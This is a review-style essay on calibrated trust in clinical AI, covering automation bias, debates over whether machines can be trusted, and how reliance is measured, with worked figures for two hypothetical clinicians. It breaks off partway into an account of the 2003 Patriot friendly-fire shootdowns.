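# Calibrated trust in clinical AI: how clinicians learn when to rely on a system, and how that is measured

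## What it means to rely on a clinical AI system well

Calibrated trust in clinical AI is trust that matches how reliable a system is, both overall and for the kind of patient being treated. AI systems now advise doctors and nurses on scans, which patients on a ward are getting worse, and what a set of symptoms might mean. This advice is often right but sometimes wrong, and clinicians can harm patients by following wrong advice or rejecting correct advice. Research on how people work with fallible automated systems began with pilots, factory operators and soldiers, well before most hospitals had much AI.

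Karraz and Shahin (2026) illustrate the difficulty with a thought experiment in *MDEF-AI*. A radiology department uses an AI system to look for lung nodules, small spots that may be early cancer, on chest X-rays. Its sensitivity is 95%, meaning that it flags 95 of every 100 patients who have a nodule and misses 5. Two consecutive patients each have a nodule. The system marks the first patient's nodule, and the radiologist looks at the mark and agrees. It misses the second patient's nodule and reports no findings, so the radiologist looks at the X-ray more briefly than she otherwise would, and the patient goes home.

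The 95% figure applied to both patients, so it could not help her tell them apart. She would have needed to know what the missed nodules tend to have in common (perhaps they are faint or lie behind the heart) and whether this film was that kind of case. Without that knowledge, she needed to read the film carefully herself and compare her reading with the system's.

Image readers like this one are the oldest of the three kinds of system that recur in studies of clinicians. Another kind, the early-warning alert, computes a risk score from the vital signs and laboratory results in a patient's record and notifies staff when the score passes a threshold. Hundreds of American hospitals installed one of these, the Epic Sepsis Model, to catch sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The third kind is the large language model (LLM), an AI system such as ChatGPT that produces text and can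 suggest diagnoses or treatments from a written description of the patient. Errors look different in each. A radiologist can look at the same image as the image reader, but when an alert system misses a patient, staff see no alert, and a mistaken LLM may give a plausible diagnosis with plausible reasons. An undated brief from AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes the clinician's role as moving from decision-maker to reviewer, and warns that people do not always review well.

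### Trust as an attitude, reliance as an act

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, two engineers at the University of Iowa. They defined trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a machine, will help a person achieve a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the person's behaviour in response to the advice, which they may follow, reject or leave unread.

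Several steps lie between trusting a system and relying on it. Lee and See argue that beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention to rely on it, and the intention leads to action only if circumstances allow. A doctor may trust a system but never open it because she has no time, or distrust it but follow it because the hospital's protocol requires it. So a questionnaire about trust is weak evidence of what clinicians do at the bedside. Lee and See also mention a 1993 laboratory result that is reason for caution. Participants who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53% of its failures, while the others caught 19%. Lee and See tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust.

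The two ways of failing also had names before clinical AI existed. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) used "misuse" for relying on automation too much and "disuse" for neglecting it. (They used "abuse" for designing or introducing automation without regard to its effects on the people who operate it.) Lee and See's examples of misuse include the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which ran aground after they failed to step in when an automated navigation system failed. The Patriot missile crews who shot down allied aircraft in 2003 are another example. For disuse, Lee and See cite paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, defines misuse and disuse in much the same way.

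Clinicians' errors in using a system's advice are usually called over-reliance, which is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance, which is rejecting correct advice. Both are judged case by case, so a doctor who follows a system in 95 of 100 cases has not over-relied if the advice was correct in all 95. Appropriate reliance means telling correct advice from wrong advice and acting accordingly. Researchers can score this using cases where the clinician and the system initially disagreed.

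Parasuraman and Riley traced much disuse to false alarms, and many false alarms to designers who had not considered how rare the condition was. Suppose, using invented but realistic numbers, that an alert catches 90% of patients who have a condition and fires wrongly for 10% of those who do not, on wards where 2% of patients have it. Among 1,000 patients, it fires for 18 of the 20 who have the condition and 98 of the 980 who do not, so about five alerts in six are false. A nurse who thinks any one alert is probably false is right, but if she ignores every alert for that reason, she is still relying on the system poorly, because she also ignores the 18 correct alerts.

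Over-reliance and under-reliance are events that can result from two tendencies, automation bias and algorithm aversion. Automation bias is the tendency to give automated advice too much weight and check it too little. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is the better guide. Automation bias can lead to a commission error, where the clinician acts on wrong advice, such as by ordering a biopsy of a harmless shadow because the system marked it. It can also lead to an omission error, where the clinician fails to act because the system gave no alert, as with the second chest X-ray.

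Karraz and Shahin would treat that last kind separately. They keep "automation bias" for advice that appears on the screen and coin "AI omission trust" for treating the absence of an alert as a sign that nothing is wrong. They argue that when a nodule is missed this way, the incident record will show only that the clinician overlooked it, not the system's part, so hospitals will undercount such errors. This seems right and important. They also argue that a common remedy, making clinicians commit to a judgment before they see the advice, cannot work where there is no advice to see. That seems too strong for image readers, since a department can ask for the radiologist's reading before anyone knows whether the system has marked the film. The argument is more convincing for an alert that runs in the background all day. The paper is conceptual and has no data on either point.

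Lee and See also distinguish three ways in which trust can match a system, of which calibration is only one. Calibration is whether the level of trust corresponds to what the system can do. Resolution is whether trust changes when the system's capability changes. If a system is right 95% of the time on sharp images and 60% of the time on blurred ones, a clinician who expects 80% accuracy on both may be about right overall, but her trust has no resolution. Specificity is whether trust attaches to the right part of the system at the right time. For example, a chest X-ray tool may be good at detecting nodules and poor at detecting fractures, or it may be good until the hospital changes its scanners.

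### Average accuracy and the patient at hand

*When the Algorithm Speaks First* (Hanhart and Zohar, 2026) uses an imagined case to show how far published figures can help a clinician. The case involves IDx-DR, a system that reads photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes and issues a result without a physician's review. The US Food and Drug Administration authorised it in April 2018. In its main trial, it detected 87.2% of patients with the disease (its sensitivity) and cleared 90.7% of those without it (its specificity). In the imagined case, a trainee eye doctor sees a 58-year-old patient who has had type 2 diabetes for 15 years and has no known eye disease. IDx-DR finds no sign of damage in a photograph that was barely good enough for the system to accept, and the trainee must decide whether to believe the result.

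The first complication is that the share of clear results that are wrong depends on how common the disease is. If 30 in every 100 patients have it, then out of 1,000 patients the system will clear about 635 healthy ones and 38 sick ones, so roughly 1 clear result in 18 is wrong. If only 10 in 100 have it, the system will clear about 816 healthy patients and 13 sick ones, so roughly 1 clear result in 65 is wrong. The trial's organisers recruited extra patients likely to have the disease, so the trial's mix of patients differs from the mix in the trainee's clinic.

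The second complication is the photograph. The trial's figures average over good images and poor ones, and this patient has a poor one.

IDx-DR's trial is old, and later systems do well in ordinary clinics. Hanhart and Zohar cite a 2026 meta-analysis by Ran and colleagues that pooled real-world results and found an area under the curve of 0.959 for disease that needs referral. This means that if someone picks at random one patient with the disease and one without, the system gives the patient with the disease the higher score about 96 times in 100. Hanhart and Zohar conclude that no improvement in the data will remove the mismatch between this figure, which also describes a population, and a decision about one person.

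Taken strictly, that is true of every drug trial and blood test, and doctors still use those. It seems more useful to read "accuracy on the case at hand" as accuracy among patients who resemble this one in the ways that matter to the system, such as image quality, type of camera or stage of disease. That can be measured, and Hanhart and Zohar themselves give a reason to do so. A tired radiologist's misses are scattered, while a model's are concentrated in whole groups of patients, in every hospital that uses it. This is bad for those groups, but it creates a pattern that clinicians could learn to anticipate, which would be impossible if the errors were random.

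Hanhart and Zohar warn against relying on the confidence score that many systems attach to their output, because a model can return a probability of 0.94 and still be badly off for a subgroup or imaging device missing from its training data. Clinicians most need a dependable score in such cases, but that is when it is least dependable.

Experience is also a poor way to learn when to rely on a system. A missed nodule may be found months later by another doctor, and the radiologist who cleared the film may never hear of it. Errors are also rare. If she reads 10,000 films a year and 1 in 100 shows a nodule, a system with 95% sensitivity will miss five of them, which leaves her very few cases for working out what the misses have in common. Reading thousands of uneventful films also wears down her attention, an effect that AHRQ calls vigilance decrement. Mistakes are also easy to overlook when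 the radiologist and the system agree. Hanhart and Zohar draw on fieldwork that Lebovitz and colleagues published in 2022, in which radiologists examined an AI output when it conflicted with their own reading. When the two matched, nothing prompted a second look, although both could be wrong.

When a system changes, what a clinician learned about its past failures may no longer apply. Ferrario, Loi and Viganò (2019), in *In AI We Trust Incrementally*, pointed out that developers retrain many models, so the same patient may get a different output depending on the date. Hanhart and Zohar describe the diagnostic systems they discuss as fixed at regulatory clearance, so this is less of a concern for those systems between versions. It is more of a concern for general-purpose LLMs, which suppliers replace often.

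Some decisions have no right answer to learn from. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that calibrating trust assumes that someone can judge whether an output was correct, and that goals and options stay fixed while the person decides. They imagine a hiker who follows correct advice about which path is shorter and is hurt in a storm because that path has no shelter. Assessing a lung nodule fits these assumptions well enough, but deciding whether a frail 85-year-old should have an operation may not, because the answer depends on what she wants, and she may be working that out during the conversation. Benk and Sokol accept calibration for well-defined problems. These problems also suit experiments, because researchers have to know the right answer to plant a wrong one.

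### Whether trust is the right word for a machine

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to speak of trusting a medical AI. Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, uses two examples to distinguish trust from reliance. Stan, a burglar, has watched Jane leave her house at nine every Monday and counts on her to do it again. Brendan, who is chronically ill and in more pain than usual, goes to his GP of 15 years, confident that she will help. Both men rely on someone, but only Brendan trusts anyone. On some of the accounts of this difference that Hatherley considers, trusting someone involves believing that she has goodwill towards you or takes your interests to heart. On others, trust places an obligation on the trusted person, who is to blame if she lets you down. An AI system has no goodwill, and when it misses a fatal disease, people look for a designer, a hospital or a supervising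 doctor to blame. On this view, a clinician can rely on the system, as everyone relies on the sun to rise, but cannot trust it.

Hatherley is mostly concerned about patients. If AI systems come to outperform doctors, doctors will have to defer to them, and patients will then depend on something that cannot care about them.

Ferrario, Loi and Viganò (2020), in *Trust does not need to be human*, replied that this assumes trust must mean what it means between people. On their account, trusting a medical AI means relying on it with little monitoring or control of the things that make it trustworthy, which doesn't require the machine to have any human qualities. Their 2019 paper had already distinguished simple trust, the willingness to rely on a system without further checking, from the belief that the system deserves that trust. For example, a junior doctor may follow a system unchecked because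 she has no time to do otherwise, without any view on whether it is good.

Mainz (2023) wrote in *Medical AI* that complaining that an algorithm is not trustworthy is like complaining that a vintage sports car does not love its owner back. People mostly care about whether the algorithm is reliable, he argued, and practitioners ought to follow one that consistently outperforms them. The claim about practitioners is harder to accept as it stands, because a system can beat a clinician on average and still be worse on a kind of case that she can recognise. She would then do better to rely on her own judgement in those cases than to follow the system every time.

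Hanhart and Zohar use Ferrario and colleagues' definition of trust to criticise medical educators. They argue that if trusting a system means checking it less, a course in calibrated trust teaches doctors to give up the checking it is meant to encourage. In their view, clinicians should trust the developers, regulators and hospitals behind a system, who can answer for their failures, and should describe their use of its output for a single patient as reliance, not trust. They allow that the disagreement may be partly about words, and under Lee and See's definition it largely is. Lee and See define trust as an attitude that comes in degrees, so a clinician with calibrated trust will have little trust in the output for a blurred photograph and will check it more carefully.

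Clinicians also have a practical reason to skip some checking, since a radiologist who rereads every film in full saves no time by having the system. Ferrario (2025) builds on this in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*. He sees no end to the philosophical dispute and proposes starting from appropriate reliance, with trust as a measure of how efficiently a person achieves it. Someone who gets the same result with less monitoring has more trust. This definition would not satisfy Hatherley, but researchers could try to measure trust defined this way.

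## How trust and reliance are measured

Researchers usually measure trust by asking people about it. One widely used questionnaire is the 12-item checklist that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000, in which people rate statements such as "The system is dependable" and "I am wary of the system" from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Some researchers use far fewer statements. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) used four, including "I trust the AI to keep my best interests in mind."

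Questionnaires with "trust" in the title can measure different things. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (2021), a review from George Mason University and the US Air Force Academy, uses a 1995 model by Mayer and colleagues to distinguish three of them. The first is a person's general readiness to trust, which comes from their personality, culture and past. The second is their opinion of how able and well-meaning a particular partner is, and the third is trust itself, the willingness to depend on that partner. Jian's checklist mostly measures the second. General readiness to trust has most influence before someone has used a system and less as experience builds up, so when clinicians are surveyed about a tool they have never used, their ratings mostly reflect their own readiness to trust.

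*Measurement of Trust in Automation* warns that researchers rely on a few popular questionnaires, some of which may be flawed, and that newcomers often write their own without validating them.

Answers to such questionnaires only moderately predict what people do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on an AI system also tended to follow its advice more often. The correlation was 0.43, so their answers accounted for about 18% of the variation in their behaviour. Behaviour can also change when trust does not. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people online to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from a text classifier that is primitive by current standards. One group also saw which words had most influenced the advice. When people in that group started with a wrong answer and the advice was right,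 they took the advice 39% of the time, compared with 30% in the other group, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Average trust was almost the same in both groups (4.40 and 4.45 out of 7).

### Monitoring, bodily signals and the US Army's toolkit

Researchers can also measure trust by observing behavior. Someone who trusts an image-reading system will probably spend less time on a film that it has cleared, or open the patient's earlier scans less often, and software can log both. This is close to Ferrario's idea of trust as getting the same result with less monitoring. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who made more use of the evidence behind the AI's advice reported relying on the AI less, as one would expect. Less monitoring doesn't necessarily indicate trust, though. A radiologist may also glance only briefly at a film because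 it is easy or her shift is nearly over.

Bodily signals are even harder to interpret. In a laboratory experiment, Zhang, Ketenci Argın and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the effect of mental workload and explanations on appropriate AI reliance*, used EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Researchers can record bodily signals continuously, whereas a questionnaire captures one moment and interrupts the work. But heart rate, pupil size and sweating also respond to effort and stress, so a change in them may have nothing to do with trust.

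The US Army Research Laboratory has tried to combine all these measures in one software package, the Human-Autonomy Teaming Trust Toolkit (HAT3). *Human-Autonomy Teaming Trust Toolkit (HAT3) Executive Summary* (Neubauer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) describes the first version, which the laboratory developed as part of its work on future combat vehicles. Researchers or commanders choose from about 40 self-report options, including Jian's checklist. The software also analyses how a crew communicates. It shows how much each person talks and on which radio network, maps who talks to whom, and counts kinds of words, on the theory that more anger or swearing could indicate a problem with trust or cohesion. As of December 2022, modules for heart-rate variability, pupil dilation, skin conductance, eye tracking and facial expressions were planned but not yet available.

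Neubauer and colleagues say that the communication and physiological measures show promise but still need full validation. How much a crew talks about its vehicle's autopilot seems to be weak evidence of trust, since a crew that talks less about it may trust it or may be busy.

### Comparing trust with accuracy

HAT3 shows a high trust score in green and a low one in red. Neubauer and colleagues acknowledge that this may have to change, because trust can also be too high. They suggest a later version might use green for calibrated trust and red for trust that is too high or too low. This would require data on the machine's performance, which they also planned to add.

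No trust score can show by itself whether a clinician's trust is well calibrated. Suppose two doctors both average 6 out of 7 on Jian's checklist, one for a system that is right in 95% of her cases and the other for a system that is right in 60%. They can hardly both be well calibrated. Even with the accuracy figures, it is hard to judge either score, because nobody knows what percentage a 6 out of 7 corresponds to.

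One way around this is to ask each doctor how often she thinks the system is right and compare her estimate with its actual accuracy, ideally for sharp and blurred images separately. Another is to change the system's accuracy during an experiment and see whether doctors' trust changes with it. According to Benk and Sokol, researchers typically do something like this to test whether trust is appropriate, but they end up measuring how much people rely on the system.

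### Two clinicians and 200 X-rays

Most measures of reliance are based on decisions. The most informative experiments use the judge-advisor system, a procedure from research on human advisers in which a person decides alone, receives advice, and then decides again.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two clinicians each read the same 200 X-rays and say whether there is a fracture, first alone and then after seeing an AI system's answer. Their first answers are identical. Both the clinician and the AI are right in 140 cases, only the clinician is right in 20, only the AI is right in 30, and neither is right in 10. Alone, each clinician therefore gets 160 cases right and the AI gets 170. With only two possible answers, the clinician and the AI agree whenever both are wrong, so they disagree only in the 50 cases where one of them is right. Neither clinician changes an answer when the AI agrees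 with it.

Clinicians A and B each switch to the AI's answer 29 times, but A ends up with more right answers. In the 30 cases where only the AI is right, A switches 21 times and B switches 15 times. In the 20 cases where only the clinician is right, A switches 8 times and B switches 14 times, so A keeps 12 right answers and B keeps 6. With the 140 cases where the clinician and the AI are both right, A has 140 + 21 + 12 = 173 right answers and B has 140 + 15 + 6 = 161.

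| Measure | Formula | Clinician A | Clinician B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | right final answers ÷ all cases | 173/200 = 86.5% | 161/200 = 80.5% |
| Agreement rate | final answers that match the AI's ÷ all cases | 179/200 = 89.5% | 179/200 = 89.5% |
| Switch rate | switches to the AI's answer ÷ first disagreements | 29/50 = 58% | 29/50 = 58% |
| Over-reliance | acceptances of wrong advice ÷ all wrong advice | 18/30 = 60% | 24/30 = 80% |
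| Under-reliance | rejections of correct advice ÷ all correct advice | 9/170 = 5% | 15/170 = 9% |
| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | switches to correct advice ÷ cases where only the AI was right at first | 21/30 = 0.70 | 15/30 = 0.50 |
| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | refusals of wrong advice ÷ cases where only the person was right at first | 12/20 = 0.60 | 6/20 = 0.30 |
| Accuracy after disagreement | right final answers after a disagreement ÷ first disagreements | 33/50 = 66% | 21/50 = 42% |

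Agreement and switch rates are the easiest figures to collect, but here they do not distinguish the two clinicians. Clinician A gained 13 cases from the AI's advice and clinician B gained only one, although both agreed with it equally often.

Over-reliance and under-reliance do separate them, but studies can report very different rates for the same behaviour depending on the denominator. Clinician A accepted wrong advice in 18 of the 30 cases where the AI was wrong, which is 60%. In 10 of those 18, the AI's advice matched a mistake she had already made. Excluding those 10 cases leaves 20, and in 8 of them she gave up a right answer for a wrong one, which is 40%. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of these measures, gives a formula that would divide the same 8 by all 50 disagreements, which makes 16%.

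Schemmer and colleagues proposed RAIR and RSR partly to remove this ambiguity. Both measures leave out every case in which the person's first answer and the AI's advice agree. If she keeps her answer in such a case, nobody can tell whether she relied on the AI or on herself, and if she changes it, she has hardly relied on either. Schemmer and colleagues keep the two measures as a pair, which makes sense because someone who accepts all advice has a perfect RAIR and an RSR of zero, and someone who rejects all of it has the reverse.

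Yes-or-no answers suit these measures. When the answer is a number, such as a dose or a probability, researchers often use the weight of advice instead, which is how far the person moved towards the advice as a share of the distance she could have moved:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a doctor first puts a patient's risk of sepsis at 20%, sees that the system puts it at 60%, and settles on 30%, she has moved 10 of the 40 percentage points toward the system's estimate, so her weight of advice is 10 ÷ 40 = 0.25. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. The weight is undefined when her first estimate equals the advice, because the formula then divides by zero. The formula also leaves out the patient's actual risk, so a weight of 0.25 may reflect too much reliance or too little.

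### Eight ways a case can go

With a yes-or-no question, the first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. Researchers label these combinations in three different ways, which Raees and Papangelis present side by side. The last two columns of the table show which combinations the two clinicians' 200 cases fall into.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view | A | B |
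|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | no label | detrimental reliance | 10 | 10 |
| wrong | wrong | right | appropriate reliance | no label | beneficial under-reliance | 0 | 0 |
| wrong | right | wrong | under-reliance | incorrect self-reliance | detrimental self-reliance | 9 | 15 |
| wrong | right | right | appropriate reliance | correct AI reliance | beneficial over-reliance | 21 | 15 |
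| right | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | incorrect AI reliance | detrimental over-reliance | 8 | 14 |
| right | wrong | right | appropriate reliance | correct self-reliance | beneficial self-reliance | 12 | 6 |
| right | right | wrong | under-reliance | no label | detrimental under-reliance | 0 | 0 |
| right | right | right | appropriate reliance | no label | beneficial reliance | 140 | 140 |

The traditional view counts every correct final answer as appropriate reliance, regardless of the clinician's first answer. This includes the 140 easy cases where the AI only confirmed what the clinician already thought. Schemmer and colleagues' appropriateness view labels only the four combinations in which the person and the AI disagreed at first.

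Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023), in *AI Shall Have No Dominion*, start from a system's influence on people's judgement, which they call technology dominance. They call its harmful side automation bias and its helpful side algorithm appreciation, and they tried the approach on four medical case studies. They use "over-reliance" for any move to the AI's answer, so a clinician who corrects her own mistake thanks to the AI shows "beneficial over-reliance", which most other researchers would not call over-reliance. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) notes that the dominance view also uses odds ratios where the appropriateness view uses proportions, so figures from the two are not interchangeable.

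The dominance view has one clear advantage for medicine, because it includes the 10 cases in which the AI confirmed a mistake. RAIR and RSR exclude them, although Lebovitz and colleagues' fieldwork suggests the AI may do harm in such cases by making a second look less likely.

Cabitza's group has since developed metrics of AI influence that go beyond agreement (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026, *Under what influence*). These metrics revealed differences that agreement scores had missed. The AI had the most influence on people reading X-rays, while people reading MRI scans strongly tended to stick to their first answers, which reduced how much the AI could help them.

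### Telling good advice from bad

RAIR and RSR can be combined into a single number for how well someone tells good advice from bad. The method comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise. The signal here is "the AI is right and I am wrong", and the response is to switch. A's hit rate is her RAIR, 0.70. Her false-alarm rate is how often she switched when she had been right, which is 1 minus her RSR, or 0.40. On the standard normal curve, these rates correspond to 0.524 and −0.253. Subtracting the second from the first gives A's sensitivity, about 0.78, usually written d′. This is different from the sensitivity of a medical test.

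For B, the hit rate is 0.50 and the false-alarm rate is 0.70, which gives a sensitivity of 0 − 0.524, or about −0.52. A sensitivity of zero would mean that her switching was unrelated to whether she or the system was right. Switching at random in 29 of the 50 disagreements would give about 166 right answers on average, which is more than B got.

In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, people who saw no highlighted words were probably just reluctant to change their minds. They switched answers in 30% of the cases where switching was right and 28% of the cases where it was a mistake. The same calculation, applied to these group averages, gives a sensitivity of about 0.04. Schemmer and colleagues noted that people kept their right answers against wrong advice 72% of the time, and took this as a sign that they could recognise wrong advice. With highlighted words, sensitivity rose to about 0.23,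 which is still low.

Sensitivity does not show how good the final decisions could have been, or whether someone follows the AI too often overall. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) address both in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They were bothered by a contradiction that clinician B illustrates. With the AI's help she gets 161 cases right, slightly more than her own 160 but well short of the AI's 170, so it seems she should have followed the AI more. Yet by the traditional classification, 24 of her 39 mistakes come from accepting wrong advice and 15 from rejecting correct advice, so her main problem seems to be over-reliance.

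Guo and colleagues resolve this by comparing people with an imaginary decision-maker who makes the best possible use of the available information. They need four quantities:

- The baseline is the better of the person alone and the AI alone, here 170 right answers.
- The benchmark is what the ideal decision-maker would achieve by choosing between the person's answer and the AI's in each case. If she can always tell who is right, that is 190, because the 10 cases where both are wrong are beyond rescue. The gap between baseline and benchmark, 20 cases, is the most that combining the two could add.
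- The reliance level is the share of disagreements in which someone takes the AI's answer. It is 29/50 = 0.58 for both clinicians and 30/50 = 0.60 for the ideal decision-maker, so by this definition both clinicians under-rely very slightly.
- The last quantity is what the ideal decision-maker would score if she had to switch exactly as often as the clinician did. With 29 switches she would place all 29 correctly and miss one chance to improve, which gives 189.

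Reliance loss, Guo and colleagues' term for the loss from switching too often or too rarely, is (190 − 189) ÷ 20 = 0.05 for both clinicians. Discrimination loss, their term for the loss from switching in the wrong cases, is (189 − 173) ÷ 20 = 0.80 for A and (189 − 161) ÷ 20 = 1.40 for B. B's loss exceeds 1 because she ends up below the baseline. Both clinicians switch about as often as they should, and nearly all of their loss comes from switching in the wrong cases.

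This helps anyone who has to train B, because general advice to trust the AI more or less would miss her main problem. Changing how much she relies on the AI could still help, since she would get nine more cases right by always following it if nobody can teach her to tell the cases apart.

The benchmark of 190 is also a high estimate, because it assumes that the X-ray and the two answers contain enough clues to settle every disagreement. Guo and colleagues treat a figure calculated this way as an upper bound. They also calculate a lower bound by grouping similar cases and finding which answer was usually better in each group. If there were no clues at all, the benchmark would fall to 170, the ideal decision-maker would always follow the AI, and both clinicians would be under-relying badly. Whether someone relies too little or too much therefore depends partly on how much can be known about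 the case.

Guo and colleagues applied the method to three older experiments with members of the public. In one, from 2021, Bansal and colleagues asked people to answer law-school admission questions with an AI's help. They found that explanations did not improve the results, and suspected over-reliance. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI somewhat too often, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions. In another, a 2019 experiment by Lai and Tan on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained very little from their answers. An experiment like that cannot show much about teamwork.

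A more recent experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), shows why it helps to measure discrimination separately. Explanations in ordinary language raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), and there was no sign that explanations affected how well they distinguished correct advice from incorrect advice. When most of the advice is right, anything that makes people accept more of it will raise a score like this, even if they get no better at spotting mistakes.

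In the X-ray example, every mistake counts the same. Guo and colleagues' method can also weight mistakes differently, so that a missed cancer counts more than an unnecessary scan, but someone has to choose the numerical weights. Benk and Sokol also apply their objection about unsettled goals to this method, but the objection is weak for a suspected fracture.

### Missing first answers and sensible deference

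Calculating RAIR, RSR, sensitivity and Guo and colleagues' losses requires a record of what the person thought before seeing the advice. In clinical work there is often no such record. An early-warning alert may reach a nurse before she has formed a view of the patient. An image-reading system may have marked the image before the radiologist opens it. A doctor may ask an LLM for a diagnosis because she does not have one. Without the first answers, nobody could split A's 18 acceptances of wrong advice into the 8 where she was right before seeing it and the 10 where she was already wrong. Researchers could then measure only some form of agreement, as in the override rates that hospitals report, and accuracy if the correct answer becomes known later.

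Researchers can require clinicians to answer before they see the AI's advice, but this takes time and may change the behaviour being measured, because clinicians who have already answered may think harder or be less willing to change their minds. Researchers can also give the same cases to clinicians who work without the AI and compare the groups. This shows whether the AI helps on average, but not which individual decisions it changed.

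Sensible behaviour can also score badly on these measures. A clinician C who gave the same first answers as A and B but always followed the AI would have a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0. She would accept 100% of the wrong advice, which is the worst possible over-reliance by the traditional measure. Yet she would get 170 cases right, nine more than B and only three fewer than A. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that if a system's errors are random, so that no one could spot them, the best policy is to follow whichever of the person and the system is more accurate on average. They cite Wang and colleagues (2008), who argued that always relying on automation would be appropriate if it were 99% reliable and the person were right half the time.

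Still, C's policy carries a risk that her score does not reflect. If the hospital changes its scanners and the AI's accuracy drops to 70%, her accuracy will drop with it, and she will not notice, though A might.

Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate if the person and the AI together outperform either one alone, rather than setting fixed targets for RAIR and RSR. A passes this test, with 173 correct cases against 160 for the person alone and 170 for the AI alone, while B and C fail. The standard is demanding, and neither group in their own experiment met it. A small margin can also decide the result. A beat the AI by three cases in 200, which could easily be luck.

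A more general problem is that RSR is based on few cases, because a good system disagrees with a good clinician only occasionally, and RSR uses only the disagreements in which the clinician was right. A's RSR of 0.60 comes from 20 cases and is compatible with a true value from about 0.39 to 0.78, while B's of 0.30 is compatible with one from about 0.15 to 0.52. These ranges overlap even with 200 X-rays each. To get enough cases, many experimenters include far more wrong advice than a working system would give. Schemmer and colleagues' classifier was right 86% of the time, but they showed participants a set of reviews on which it was right only half the time. People may well behave differently, however, when half the advice is wrong.

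### What researchers have measured so far

Raees and Papangelis found 22 experiments from 2018 to 2025 that measured appropriate reliance by what people did. Ten used the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view. Accuracy was the most common measure, used in 16 studies, followed by over-reliance in 13. Only eight measured under-reliance separately, so people may reject good advice more often than the literature suggests.

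In 20 of the 22 studies, the participants were novices, mostly recruited online for a small payment. They judged loan applications, identified birds or found their way through mazes, and in seven studies the "AI" was simulated. Cabitza and colleagues' work with medical cases is an exception. Raees and Papangelis doubt that findings from people with little knowledge of a task and little at stake will carry over to people who know the task well and have a stake in the result. That doubt seems justified for clinicians. A radiologist's first answer is usually more reliable than a novice's guess about a hotel review, so she has more to lose by giving it up, and she may recognise a bad suggestion that a novice would miss.

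Almost all the measures also assume that a person either accepts or rejects a single answer. But an LLM may offer a doctor five possible diagnoses with reasons for each, and she may order a test for the third and ignore the rest. Raees and Papangelis note that there is often no fixed right answer to score such systems against, and that they may need different measures, which few researchers have explored. They also found little work on how reliance changes over time, although clinicians will use the same system for months or years.

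Studies in healthcare more often have the right participants, but few of them measure calibration. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies published between January 2015 and October 2025, of which 57 measured trust. Forty-one used self-report, and 17 looked at behaviour, such as how often clinicians overrode the AI. Only six used a calibration metric, which compares trust or reliance with whether the AI was right. Some studies used more than one kind of measure. Strong and colleagues concluded that the literature was too mixed to show how far clinicians' stated trust differs from their behaviour, and they recommend collecting ratings, behaviour and calibration metrics together.

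Twenty-eight of the 57 studies reported that trust, confidence or willingness to use the system went up, which may be good or bad depending on the system. Ten reported over-reliance or other harmful effects, and 11 reported that clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence. Since only six studies used a calibration metric, at least five of those 11 must have based this finding on something else, such as more accurate diagnoses. More accurate diagnoses are weak evidence of a match, because accuracy also goes up when clinicians follow a system that is more accurate than they are with no idea when it is wrong, as clinician C does.

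## What the Patriot shootdowns taught about training operators

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, US Army crews shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew, with Patriot, a ground-based system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, saw an "absolute trust in automation" among the operators and asked the Army Research Laboratory how it had come about. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, led the laboratory's study. He and his colleagues later wrote several reports about training people for supervisory control, in which a person monitors a machine as it carries out a task and steps in when needed.

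### How two friendly aircraft came to be targets

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the launch; in automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, traces the logic of the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s designed to hit nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, in busier skies, where objects are much easier to misidentify. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode.

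That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews switched to automatic mode against Iraq's Scuds because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to manage each step of an interception. Hawley recalls stories of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no crew hit one, and the Army was very pleased with the system. But Theodore Postol, a prominent critic, told a congressional committee in 1992 that optical evidence pointed to a high miss rate.

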